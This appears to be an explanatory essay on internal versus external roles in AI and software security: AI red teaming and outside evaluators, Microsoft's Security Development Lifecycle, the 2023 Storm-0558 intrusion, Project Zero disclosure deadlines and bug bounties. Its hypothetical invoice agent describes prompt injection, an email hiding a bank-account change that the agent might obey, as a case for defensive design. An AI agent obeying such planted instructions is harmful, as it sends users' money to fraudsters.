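# Who takes part in designing safe AI products: internal engineers and external researchers

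## The two roles and the stages at which they can act

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) products employ people to keep those products from causing harm. Researchers at universities, nonprofits, consultancies and government institutes examine many of the same products from outside. Both groups look for ways a product could fail, but they usually join the work at different times and have different powers when they find a problem.

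Internal safety staff are employees of the developer whose job is the safety or security of its products. External researchers do not work for the developer but examine its product, whether or not it asked them to. The design process includes every decision from the first requirements through release and later changes. Under the common, narrower view of design as a drawing or a specification, hardly any outsider would take part.

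A threat model is a written account of who or what could cause harm through a product, and how. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. Testers use the threat model to decide which attackers to imitate, so they will probably not test for a danger that nobody wrote down. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to Prussian war games of the early 19th century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. They criticize AI companies for narrowing the practice to testing what they have already built. In the older sense, a red team challenged the assumptions of a plan before anyone approved it, so it could start work before a product exists.

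A third-party evaluation is a test of a model (the trained system at the core of an AI product) or its safeguards by an organisation other than the developer. In a methodology review, outsiders check how a developer ran its own tests without repeating them. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside the developer, with access to internal systems and staff. Beth Barnes, who runs the nonprofit evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that an embedded evaluator sits with the team that runs the tests and makes sure nobody fudges them. Embedded evaluators are still external researchers because another organisation employs them.

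### An invoice agent, from requirements to monitoring

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that reads a customer's email, picks out the invoices and pays them. (An agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.) The product's threat model could start with three risks. A fraudster could send an invoice for goods that nobody ordered. A fraudster could also hide a sentence in an email saying that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the model might act on it because it receives its owner's instructions and the email as one stream of text. Even without a fraudster, the agent could misread a decimal point.

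Product managers and executives make the first safety decision when they set the requirements: whether the agent may send money by itself or only prepare payments for a person to approve. Internal safety staff advise them if consulted. External researchers rarely know that such a product is planned, though the company could hire one to argue against the plan. Majumdar and colleagues want a red team at this stage to make the people in charge spell out what the system must never do. Changing the decision now only requires editing a document, whereas later it could mean removing unattended payment after customers have bought the product for that feature and reorganised their accounts departments around it.

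When engineers design the architecture, they decide whether the component that reads email can also make payments. They could limit the language model to filling in a form (supplier, amount, account number) and have a small conventional program pay only accounts on an approved list. An instruction hidden in an email could then corrupt the form, but it could not by itself send money to an unapproved account. The company's security engineers have the most influence at this stage, and external researchers have some if the company shows them the design. To separate reading from payment after release, the company would have to rebuild the connections between the two components, repeat its tests and move every customer to the new version. Majumdar and colleagues similarly argue that monitoring and human control should be part of the architecture from the beginning.

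During training, the staff who prepare the data and rewards decide whether to reward the agent only for paying invoices or also for stopping to ask when an invoice looks odd. Almost no outsider sees their work, apart from an embedded evaluator. Changing this decision later means training and testing again. Many firms would buy the language model from a larger developer, which would make their own safety staff external researchers in relation to the model.

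For the most capable models, Barnes puts the important check even earlier, before training starts. She thinks a developer should judge how close its best existing model is to being dangerous and ask which safeguards will be ready by the time a bigger one exists. Once a model is trained, thieves can steal it, staff can misuse it, and a company that has spent an enormous sum on it will find it hard to leave it unused.

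By the testing stage, there is a system to attack. The safety decision is the pass mark, meaning how many forged invoices in a thousand the agent may pay before the company refuses to ship it. Internal testers can propose a number, but management decides whether to accept it. Hired outsiders often join at this stage, and late. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems are capable of, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the usual notice is 10 to 14 days before public release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, treats at least 20 business days as often necessary. If the outsiders discover in the last week that hidden text in emails works, there is time to add a filter for suspicious phrases but not to build a new architecture.

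At release, executives choose between shipping to everyone, shipping to a few customers with a low payment limit, and waiting. Safety staff can argue for any of these, but outsiders have a say only if a contract or law gives them one. Barnes points out that a company can withdraw a model that it hasn't given away for others to run, so release is more reversible than it sounds. However, withdrawing the agent doesn't recover money it has already sent to a fraudster.

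After release, the company's operations and safety staff still decide what to record and who may switch the agent off. Customers who notice strange payments can press for changes, and so can external researchers. The researchers can now buy the product and test it, sometimes for a reward under a bug bounty (a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws). Adding more logging in the second year may take little engineering time, but it cannot recover records of a fraud from the first.

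Outsiders therefore gain influence over the invoice agent at about the time structural changes become difficult. The payment ceiling, by contrast, is a number in a settings file and is nearly as easy to lower in the third year as on the first day. The argument for involving outsiders early therefore applies mainly to decisions that many others depend on, such as the separation of reading from paying.

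### Four meanings of taking part

People can take part in this process in four ways. They may be informed, which means the developer shows them plans, systems or results. They may advise, though the developer is free to ignore their advice. They may have the power to stop a release. Or they may be able to publish, which means telling customers, regulators or the public what they found without needing the developer's permission.

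Having one of these powers does not mean having the others. An engineer who works on the invoice agent may know every weakness in it but have no right to discuss any of them outside the company. A university researcher who buys a subscription can publish what she finds, but she has no more information than any other customer.

METR's early work shows how easily observers confuse the four. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the group early access to their language models, GPT-4 and Claude, and many people took it for an auditor. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, Barnes said it was not one. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no power to tell the companies what to do, and afterwards needed their permission to publish research from the work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the same confusion, adds that nobody formally expected the findings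 to inform the release decision. METR had some information and could only offer advice.

Barnes later described better terms to 80,000 Hours. Findings should reach the people who make the decision. The evaluator should be free to say when the company has declined its recommendation. Employees should see what the company told the evaluator, so that they can check its accuracy. This last condition makes outside evaluation depend on insiders, because an evaluator who sees only what management chooses to show needs someone on the staff who would notice an omission.

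Evaluators can gain more access without gaining much more freedom to publish. Anthropic is developing three tiers for its evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and the third adds employee-like access but carries much the same right to publish as the second. The power to stop a release is harder for outsiders to get. NPR found no law that requires third-party evaluation, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it for large developers. A right to publish may partly substitute for that power, since a company that expects a damning report has a reason to delay the release, but the company still makes the decision.

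### Knowledge inside, independence outside

Insiders usually know more, and know it earlier, because they are present when their colleagues make the choices. They can also test at a scale that outsiders struggle to match. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes how a member of Anthropic's internal Frontier Red Team launched a thousand copies of a model against simulated targets with instructions to steal data. This was a small part of the thousands of tests the team ran in October 2024. An outsider would have needed permission and a working connection to do the same, and Barnes has complained that connections to unreleased models kept failing while METR was trying to use them.

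The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, gives the main role to internal teams, which assess what a model can do and whether the safeguards against misuse are good enough. Third parties can then confirm the claims, apply independent methods and supply expertise that the company lacks. This division of labour suits the Forum's members because they keep control of the process, but it also follows from the fact that they have the information.

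Outsiders usually have less to lose than a company's staff when a test finds a problem. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the British evaluator Apollo Research, told Mint that companies in a race can easily talk themselves into cutting a test short, though he has a stake in the argument because Apollo does third-party evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) bases the same conclusion on the poor record of self-checking in other industries, and proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety claims with deep access to confidential information. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence described the standard practice as companies writing and grading their own tests. The people who overlooked a danger in the design may then overlook it again in the test. Outsiders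 with other training can think of attacks that the staff did not.

Knowledge inside a company does not always reach the people who make decisions, or change their minds. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed people in China who do red teaming or work close to it, and found that resistance and inertia in their organisations made the testing less effective. Outside evaluators, in turn, are not always fully independent. METR has disclosed that its need for unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise has probably crossed paths with the industry. Anthropic's own conditions for an outside evaluator, as listed in Infobae's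 *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), are expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. If Bloomfield is right, the first two are hard to meet together.

So insiders tend to have early knowledge and outsiders tend to be independent, but any particular case can be an exception. A useful check is whether the insiders' early knowledge changed the product, and whether the outsiders found something that the staff had missed or had known but not said.

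### Beth Barnes's move from OpenAI

Barnes has held both roles. According to her official biography, METR's *Beth Barnes*, she helped to develop safety targets at OpenAI and tested code-writing models before release for misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intend). Barnes and others at OpenAI also contributed to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which called for work on third-party auditing on the grounds that outsiders could not check what developers claimed about themselves.

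Barnes left in the summer of 2022, after three years. She told TIME for a March 2024 profile that she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. She had also been one of the most openly critical employees, and expected to be more comfortable and more effective arguing for safety practices from outside. She described herself as poor at office politics and bad at hiding disagreement. The argument for a neutral body would apply to anyone in her position, but the second reason depends on temperament, and a more diplomatic colleague might have done better to stay. Barnes started the evaluation work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, under the name ARC Evals, and it became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023.

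She was not fully independent of OpenAI at first. When she left, she signed a release promising not to disparage the company or reveal that the promise existed, and she did not sell the last of her equity in it until 2023. She told AXRP that she had thought the non-disparagement clause allowed true and reasonable criticism, that she had more or less forgotten it, and that she had pledged 80% of the equity to charity. Still, readers of her group's early work could not have known about the agreement. Brundage and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, want disclosure of financial ties and a cooling-off period for anyone who moves between the industry and auditing.

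By early 2025 Barnes had a low opinion of joining an AI company to change its culture. She said many who had tried had given up and left. She still saw good reasons for some safety people to work inside, because somebody has to get safeguards into the real product, run tests if the company turns outsiders away, and blow the whistle if it misleads regulators. But she thought most general safety research belonged outside, where it is easier to share with other researchers and competing companies. Her evidence may be skewed, since people who resign over safety are visible, while someone who stays and quietly gets a payment ceiling lowered is rarely noticed.

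These interviews and the older surveys are good evidence of why people chose a role, but they are too old to show reliably what access either group has now. Ren and colleagues published in 2025 and cite a still older survey, in which 98% of leading experts favoured measures such as third-party audits and external red teams. Barnes's complaint in *The most important graph in AI right now* that companies were not eager to take embedded evaluators dates from February 2025. In October 2026, six METR researchers had company computers and office space at Anthropic.

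## Security engineers inside the product process: Microsoft since 2002

Microsoft has tried for more than twenty years to put security engineers into every stage of the design process. Its products were mostly operating systems and server programs, and the usual danger was a programming mistake that let a stranger take over a computer. Still, much like the staff in the invoice example, its security staff could see problems early but needed other people to act on them.

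### The memo and the halt in development

In the early 2000s, attackers focused on Microsoft, especially Internet Information Services (IIS), its program for running websites. The research firm Gartner told its clients to stop using IIS, though it seldom advises against specific programs, according to CyBOK's *Secure Software Lifecycle*, part of a reference work on computer security.

On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, emailed every employee about what he called trustworthy computing. He wrote that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should choose security. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprinted the whole email, with some mockery of Gates for citing as a model a change to the Outlook email program that Microsoft had taken years to make. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002),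 published a week after the email, explained how to judge whether the company kept its word.

The work had started before Gates wrote his memo. Steve Lipner, then Microsoft's director of security assurance, described it later in 2002 in Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. An internal team called the Secure Windows Initiative had been training product teams and helping them review designs and code since early 2000. In November and December 2001, the group building the core of .NET, Microsoft's new programming platform, stopped everything except security work until it was comfortable shipping the product, and some members of the Initiative took part. The security staff then drew up a similar plan for Windows, which senior managers approved in December, weeks before the memo.

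Lipner nevertheless thought that security work in every development group would not have happened without the company-wide initiative. His team had a plan and a precedent, but most of the people who had to carry out the plan did not report to him.

In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 colleagues in a room that held roughly 950 at a time. On 1 February, everyone who contributed to Windows stopped writing features. Directions on Microsoft (2002), which follows the company, reported a freeze for February, but Lipner says the security work also took up March. The developers first wrote threat models. They also reviewed code, attacked their own software and looked for functions they could switch off. An individual developer had to sign off every file in Windows. Reviewers gave top priority to the sample code that comes with Windows. It doesn't run as part of the system,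 but other programmers copy it into their own products, along with any mistakes in it.

Many services that used to run on every machine now stayed off until someone needed them, or ran with fewer privileges. Lipner ran into one of the new defaults when he tried to copy files into a shared folder and got an "Access Denied" message. Other machines could read a shared folder but could write to it only if the owner allowed it.

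All this happened late in the design process. Windows Server 2003, the next version due, already had its functions and was being tested by users. Lipner and his colleague Michael Howard, who had helped run the training, call the timing a historical accident in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005). Early involvement does not replace a late review, which covers the finished version and reaches old code that developers have carried over unchanged, so Microsoft still kept a late "security push" in its process.

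### From training to patches

Microsoft turned the emergency measures into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner dated its launch to July 2004, after senior leadership had approved it. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) reports that other teams often complained that the rules suited only Windows. The company therefore kept one process but let its requirements vary by product. In March 2005, Howard told Naraine that the process was mandatory for about 90% of products (*Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, 2005). Some stand-alone programs, such as games for very young children, were exempt.

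Training came first, with a refresher every year. Lipner and Howard thought that most graduates arrived without the skills to write secure software. Even those who had taken a security course had usually studied encryption rather than buffer overruns. A buffer overrun is a common mistake in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and an attacker can sometimes use the overflow to run his own code.

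At the requirements stage, the product team asked the central security team for an adviser, whom Microsoft called a "security buddy". The adviser reviewed the team's plans, recommended changes and told its managers whether the security work was on schedule. The same person stayed with the product until release. Advisers were supposed to help teams solve their own problems, because Microsoft deliberately kept the central team small.

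During design, the team set out the structure of the software and identified the components its security depended on. It listed the parts of the product an attacker could reach, called the attack surface, and questioned anything that enlarged it. It wrote a threat model for each component. It could also set its own conditions for release. For example, a team updating a heavily attacked product might decide not to ship until the new version had gone for some time without an outsider reporting a flaw the team had missed.

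When programmers started writing code, they had to follow rules such as using safer methods for handling text. They ran tools that scan source code for known kinds of mistakes. Testers also used fuzzing, feeding a program malformed input to see whether it breaks. People still read the code because the tools missed some mistakes. The security push followed once all the functions were in place.

The Final Security Review took place two to six months before the software was finished. The central team ran it so that someone outside the product team would examine the software. The reviewers started with a questionnaire and an interview. They also rechecked every bug that the product team had first labelled a security problem and later reclassified as harmless. Those bugs deserve a second look because a team with a deadline has a reason to decide that a bug is harmless. For a major release, the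 reviewers added a penetration test, sometimes with outside contractors.

No product under the SDL could ship without this review, so an unfinished review could hold a release. The consequences of a bad result are less clear. Lipner and Howard say the review gave the product team and top management a picture of how well the software would withstand attack, rather than a simple pass or fail. If the reviewers found a pattern of flaws, the product team was supposed to go back to the earlier stage that had let them through. The central team therefore had a guaranteed right to examine and advise, but Lipner and Howard do not describe a veto. It also had months in which its advice could change the product, while outside testers of AI models usually get 10 to 14 days.

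After release, the central team investigated flaws that outsiders reported. It might issue a fix and also update the scanning tools or order a review of a whole subsystem, so a report about one product could change how Microsoft built later ones.

Lipner and Howard preferred to staff the central security team with employees rather than outsiders, because its members needed to talk to developers frequently and see confidential plans. Consultants could still help to build and train the team. Lipner and Howard were defending their own department, but their reason is practical, since an outsider who arrives for the final review wasn't there eighteen months earlier, when a programmer needed to ask about an awkward design choice.

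Many companies now also use security champions, developers who act for the security team within their own group. Microsoft's security buddy was instead a member of the security team assigned to a product. A champion knows the code and hears about changes as soon as colleagues propose them, but her manager usually has a release date to meet, and her security work competes with her programming. An adviser from the central team is more independent of the product group but learns about many decisions second-hand. Lipner and Howard wanted security skills in every product team but kept the final review outside it. This seems right, because a champion can replace much of the adviser's daily work but should not judge whether her own group's product is ready.

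### A small threat model

Lipner's team generally agreed that threat modelling was the most important part of the SDL. To model threats, a team lists the assets it must protect and every way of reaching them, then considers what harm could come by each route and how likely it is. It then chooses a countermeasure for each threat.

In the safer design of the invoice agent from the previous section, for example, a language model only fills in a form, and a small conventional program pays accounts on an approved list. That list is an asset, because anyone who can add an account to it can receive money. Suppose there are three ways to change it.

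| Way in | Threat | Likelihood | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings page for the accounts staff | A fraudster steals a clerk's password and adds his own account | High | A second employee confirms each new account |
| Import function for supplier records from the accounting software | Any machine on the network sends in a false record | High if the function does not check the sender | Accept records only from a sender that proves its identity, and leave the function off unless a customer needs it |
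| Backup file | An employee edits a stored copy of the list and restores it | Low | Check a digital signature before loading the file |

The flaw in the import function resembles a real one that Howard discusses in Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing*. Anonymous users could reach code over a network when only administrators should have had access. The code also contained a mistake, and the design exposed it to everyone. A reviewer who reads the import function line by line may conclude that it handles each record correctly and never ask who is allowed to send one.

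The table is of little use unless people then act on it. Programmers build the identity check, reviewers read the import code first, and a tester sends a record from an unknown machine to make sure the program refuses it.

The team added the approved list to counter instructions hidden in emails, but the list gave attackers a new target. The threat model still doesn't cover a genuine supplier who doubles the amount on an invoice. He doesn't need to change the list, and none of the three countermeasures would stop him. The likelihoods are also guesses, though a team that has seen earlier attacks will guess better.

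### What the bulletin counts can show

Microsoft published early results in 2004. Windows Server 2003 had 9 security bulletins rated critical or important in its first 320 days on the market, compared with 40 for Windows 2000 over the same period. (A bulletin is a public notice that describes one or more flaws and supplies a fix.) Bulletins for the database program SQL Server fell from 13 to 3 after an update that had gone through a security push, and bulletins for the mail program Exchange fell from 7 to 1.

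Lipner presented the SDL at a conference that December, and he and Howard updated the paper the following March. Naraine gives the paper's counts as 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003. Lipner and Howard write that their chart covers the year after each release, but that is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures, because Windows 2000 would have needed 22 more serious bulletins in the six weeks after day 320. Perhaps the period was longer, or the two counts followed different rules. The number of bulletins fell by about 78% between the two releases on the earlier figures, and by 61% on the paper's.

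Microsoft's staff also re-rated its old security bulletins, because the company had only three severity levels when it released Windows 2000 and later added a fourth, "important", as it explained in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004). Some adjustment was necessary to compare Windows 2000 with Windows Server 2003, but the people who decided which old flaws had been serious worked for the company that wanted to show an improvement. An outside analyst challenged the comparison within days, according to Neowin's *Windows Server 2003 Security Record Questioned*.

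Even with perfect counting, the comparison lacks a control group, meaning a similar product that went through the same period without the new process. It shows that the number of bulletins fell, but not how far it would have fallen anyway. Windows Server 2003 contained older code, and by 2003 outsiders had spent three years finding flaws in Windows 2000 for Microsoft to fix. The SQL Server and Exchange comparisons have the same weakness, since each follows one program over time and the easiest flaws tend to be found first. But people were probably searching Microsoft's products harder in 2003 than in 2000, which would make the SDL look less effective than it was. Counting flaws in both versions of Windows over the same months would have removed at least this last difference.

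Lipner and Howard admitted that their samples were small and that it was too early for conclusive claims, though by the end of the paper they were calling the process effective. Their most persuasive example is IIS, the program that Gartner had told its clients to abandon. In the two years after releasing a new version, Microsoft issued only one security bulletin for it, about a component that was off by default. The security work probably contributed to this improvement, but the bulletin count doesn't show how much was due to threat models, code reviews or switching components off.

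Later figures had similar problems. Microsoft reported that Windows Vista was on track for about half as many vulnerabilities as Windows XP Service Pack 2, despite having more code, and credited the SDL. But Service Pack 2 had already received security changes from the same effort, so both products in the comparison reflected that work. Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Security Development Life Cycle (SDL) Metrics* describes a public quarrel over whether counts of publicly discovered flaws could prove that Microsoft's way of building security into development worked. The participants largely agreed that the general approach was worthwhile.

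### Do late fixes cost more?

The usual argument for involving security staff early is that mistakes take far more work to correct later, when hundreds of lines of code, the tests and the manual may depend on them.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced the evidence for the belief that errors cost more to fix the later they are found. Nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which used data from large projects in the 1970s, or to related work. One later report listed nine sources for the rising cost of errors, but only Boehm's book had real data from several projects. Others included invented examples and a pen-and-paper exercise. Yet when the researchers surveyed professional developers about eleven common rules of software engineering, the developers agreed most strongly with this one.

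They then tested the rule on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time in detail, along with the phases in which each defect entered the product and was removed. The researchers estimated the effort per fix by dividing the time a team spent on a defect-removal task by the number of defects it removed. Defects that had stayed in the product longer did not take consistently or substantially more effort to fix than those the team fixed soon after introducing them.

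The study seriously weakens the general rule, but it addresses only part of the security question because it covers only fixes made before delivery. If a flaw turns up after release, the developer has to distribute a patch, customers have to install it, and attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. Programmers' time logs don't capture any of this. The study also covers defects of every kind, about a quarter of them in documentation. An average over so many small repairs is weak evidence about rare structural changes, such as separating the part of the invoice agent that reads email from the part that pays.

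The projects were also unusual in that all of them used the Team Software Process, a method from the institute that employed two of the authors. Menzies and colleagues argue that the method mainly improves record-keeping and would not by itself remove a large effect. But it includes personal reviews and inspections by colleagues at each stage, so its users may have caught the expensive mistakes early. Boehm gave a similar explanation for a missile defence project in which the cost of fixes rose only slowly because the team had dealt with the risks in its architecture at the start. If he was right, low costs late in a project can result from early care. Most of the 171 projects were also short, with a typical team of six or seven, and Boehm's data showed that the cost of fixes rose more slowly in small projects than in large ones.

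The evidence on the other side isn't strong either. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but they did not supply the raw data. A company should therefore not justify an early security review by promising to save a hundred times its cost. Better reasons are that harm can occur before a fix arrives and that a structure is hard to change once other things depend on it. Lipner and Howard add that threat modelling prevents some flaws from being introduced, which is plausible, though such flaws are almost impossible to count.

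### The 2023 intrusion and the review board

In May and June 2023, a group with ties to China that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior American officials on Microsoft's servers. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body of public officials and private experts, investigated. According to its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

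They had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft's systems use to certify that a user has logged in. With it, they could issue themselves valid passes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but delayed because of difficulties with the work on its consumer key systems. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a second flaw it also worked for business and government accounts.

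The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion first. Its security staff saw unusual access to its mail on 15 June, and the next day they got alerts from a rule they had written themselves and named Big Yellow Taxi. The rule depended on a log of who had opened which mailbox, which the department had only because it paid for a premium licence. The department contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Ten days later, Microsoft discovered that the intruders' access tokens were signed with its own key. Its staff drew up 46 hypotheses about how this could have happened, but when the Cyber Safety Review Board reported, the company still did not know how or when it had lost the key.

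The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. In 2021, Microsoft let an employee of a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network without detecting the compromise. Microsoft also published an inaccurate account of the likely cause in September 2023. It admitted the error to the Board in November but did not correct the public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions.

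Much of this lay outside the original SDL, which was designed mainly to keep flaws out of software before customers received it. Retiring old keys and watching for their misuse are part of running a service, which continues long after a final review. A threat model could still have helped. If engineers had listed the signing keys as assets and asked what a thief could do with each one, they would probably have had to consider whether a consumer key could open a government mailbox. The Cyber Safety Review Board wants cloud providers to base their identity controls on a rigorous threat model.

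Microsoft's staff knew more about the key than any outsider could, including that it was overdue for retirement, but they did not retire it. The State Department knew nothing about the key but had a reason to watch its own mail. It could do so only with logs that Microsoft sold as an extra, which customers on cheaper licences did not have. The Cyber Safety Review Board therefore recommends that cloud providers supply a minimum standard of logs by default at no extra charge. The company selling the invoice agent faces the same choice when it decides which payment records its customers can see.

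Microsoft had kept its security process since 2002, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found a series of management decisions that together pointed to a culture in which security investment and risk management had lost priority. The Board could investigate and publish its findings, but only recommend changes to Microsoft. It asked the chief executive and the directors to take charge of the security culture, publish a plan with dates and hold senior officers to it. It also suggested that they consider telling product teams to put new features second until security had substantially improved, which was almost the same instruction Gates had given in 2002.

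Microsoft had announced a Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the Board reported, and expanded it in May 2024. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told employees to choose security when it conflicted with another priority. This time the company also tied part of its top executives' pay to progress on security. In an April 2025 progress report, Microsoft said it had moved the service that signs consumer passes to better protected machines. Like the bulletin counts of 2004, this is the company's assessment of its own work. The Board cannot check it because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

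## Outside testers and finished software: bug bounties and penetration tests

Many software companies, like Microsoft, hear from outsiders mainly through penetration tests (commissioned attempts to break into a product) and reports sent in after release. By then the product exists, and employees have to decide what to do about each finding.

### From a private report to publication

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which an outsider who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company first, then publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. If she published it immediately, attackers would learn about it at the same time as the company, but if she told only the company, it might do nothing.

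The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a team of Google employees who look for flaws in widely used software. They are external researchers when they examine an Apple product. According to Google Project Zero (2019), they report flaws in Google's own browser, Chrome, through the same channel as outsiders.

The researcher sends the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) a detailed technical description of the flaw and the date it will become public. She often suggests a fix too. The vendor confirms the problem, writes a patch, tests it and ships it to users. Project Zero offers to check the patch, because a first attempt sometimes leaves part of the flaw in place or introduces another. On the announced date, the team makes its record of the flaw public.

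Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has also announced that a report exists within about a week of making it, without describing the flaw. Willis (2025) explains that a chip maker can finish a patch long before phone makers that use its chips deliver it to their customers. If the phone makers know about the report, they can ask for the patch. The team's *Reporting Transparency* lists, for example, a report about part of Apple's macOS from 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

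Google's researchers adopted disclosure deadlines after more than a decade of letting vendors choose when flaws were published. Vendors had taken over six months to release many fixes, and had never released some. Of the four ways of taking part in the design process, these researchers could only publish, and they had agreed not to do so until the vendor was ready. A deadline gave vendors a reason to fix flaws faster.

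By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws before Project Zero's deadline. The team reports that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team chose these two examples itself, and the vendors may have had other reasons to speed up. Some vendors also fixed flaws reported by Project Zero ahead of those that came without a deadline, so other researchers' reports may have waited longer.

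Until recently, if a vendor shipped a patch within 90 days of a bug report, Google Project Zero gave users another 30 days to install it before publishing the details. In the example in its *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77. On 13 November 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*), the team replaced this rule with a fixed deadline of 90 days after the report, whether or not a patch exists. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). A vendor that still needed 47 days in 2028 would ship its patch 17 days after the details became public.

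The team shortened the deadline because AI language models help attackers find the same flaws and work out from a patch which flaw it fixes, so keeping the details secret protects users less than it used to. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

Its records suggest that the new policy depends heavily on vendors becoming faster. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day grace period, which the new policy abolishes. Without the grace period, about 15% of the flaws would have become public before a patch, instead of 3%. The true figure might have been lower, since some vendors would probably have hurried if they couldn't get an extension. But 30 days is much shorter than 90, and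 *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) found that flaws in released versions of Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, took an average of 81 days to patch. The average for Firefox was 74 days. A few very slow repairs could have raised these averages.

Project Zero used to argue that publishing an unfixed flaw did little harm. Attackers usually need to combine several flaws, the team typically published only one, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could have managed without it. AI weakens this argument. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand describes building a working attack in half an hour, with a language model's help, from published patches for React, a popular toolkit for websites. If attacks can now be built that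 quickly, keeping a flaw secret for long is less useful, but missing the deadline for a fix also does more damage.

Project Zero is phasing in the shorter deadline because vendors told it that some of them might stop trying if they could not meet an immediate cut. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, expects software maintainers to burn out, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic has nevertheless made a similar change, cutting its deadline for the flaws it reports to others from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. If most vendors can keep up, users will be exposed for less time, but no results exist yet.

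### What Chrome and Firefox got for their bounties

A bug bounty adds money to this process. The company announces which products outsiders may test and what it will pay. Its staff try to reproduce each reported flaw, judge how serious it is and check whether somebody has already reported it. The first valid report of a flaw earns the reward, and later ones typically earn nothing. The company pays only for results, whereas in a penetration test it pays for the testers' time even if they find nothing.

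Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of the Chrome and Firefox bounties.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Number of rewards | 501 | 190 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |
| Size of a reward | mostly $500 or $1,000, occasionally $10,000 or so | $3,000 |

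Bug bounties accounted for about a quarter of the flaws that Google and Mozilla each patched and announced in their browsers, Chrome and Firefox. Google paid for more than two and a half times as many reports as Mozilla while spending almost the same amount. Its average reward was under $1,200, but it attracted people to the search by offering a few large prizes.

Finifter and colleagues concluded that bounties compared favourably with hiring. They assumed that a developer on a browser security team costs $500 a day, based on a salary of $100,000 plus overheads. The Chrome bounty cost $485 a day and the Firefox bounty $658, according to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*, so each cost roughly as much as one developer. Google paid 371 rewards for flaws in released versions of Chrome, while its most productive internal researcher found 263.

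The advantage over the best insider is smaller than it looks. Google spent about $400,000 on those 371 rewards, or $1,080 per flaw. If the internal researcher found his 263 flaws over the same three years and cost $150,000 a year, each flaw cost about $1,700. An ordinary researcher would find fewer flaws and look much more expensive. But the reward totals leave out the time employees spend checking reports, including worthless ones. Employees can also advise colleagues on a design before it contains any flaws, which bounties don't pay for.

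Bounties are cheap partly because outsiders aren't paid for searches that find nothing. Most people who earned a reward from either programme earned only one, and bounty hunting didn't usually pay as well as a full-time job. Google and Mozilla each hired at least three of the successful external researchers.

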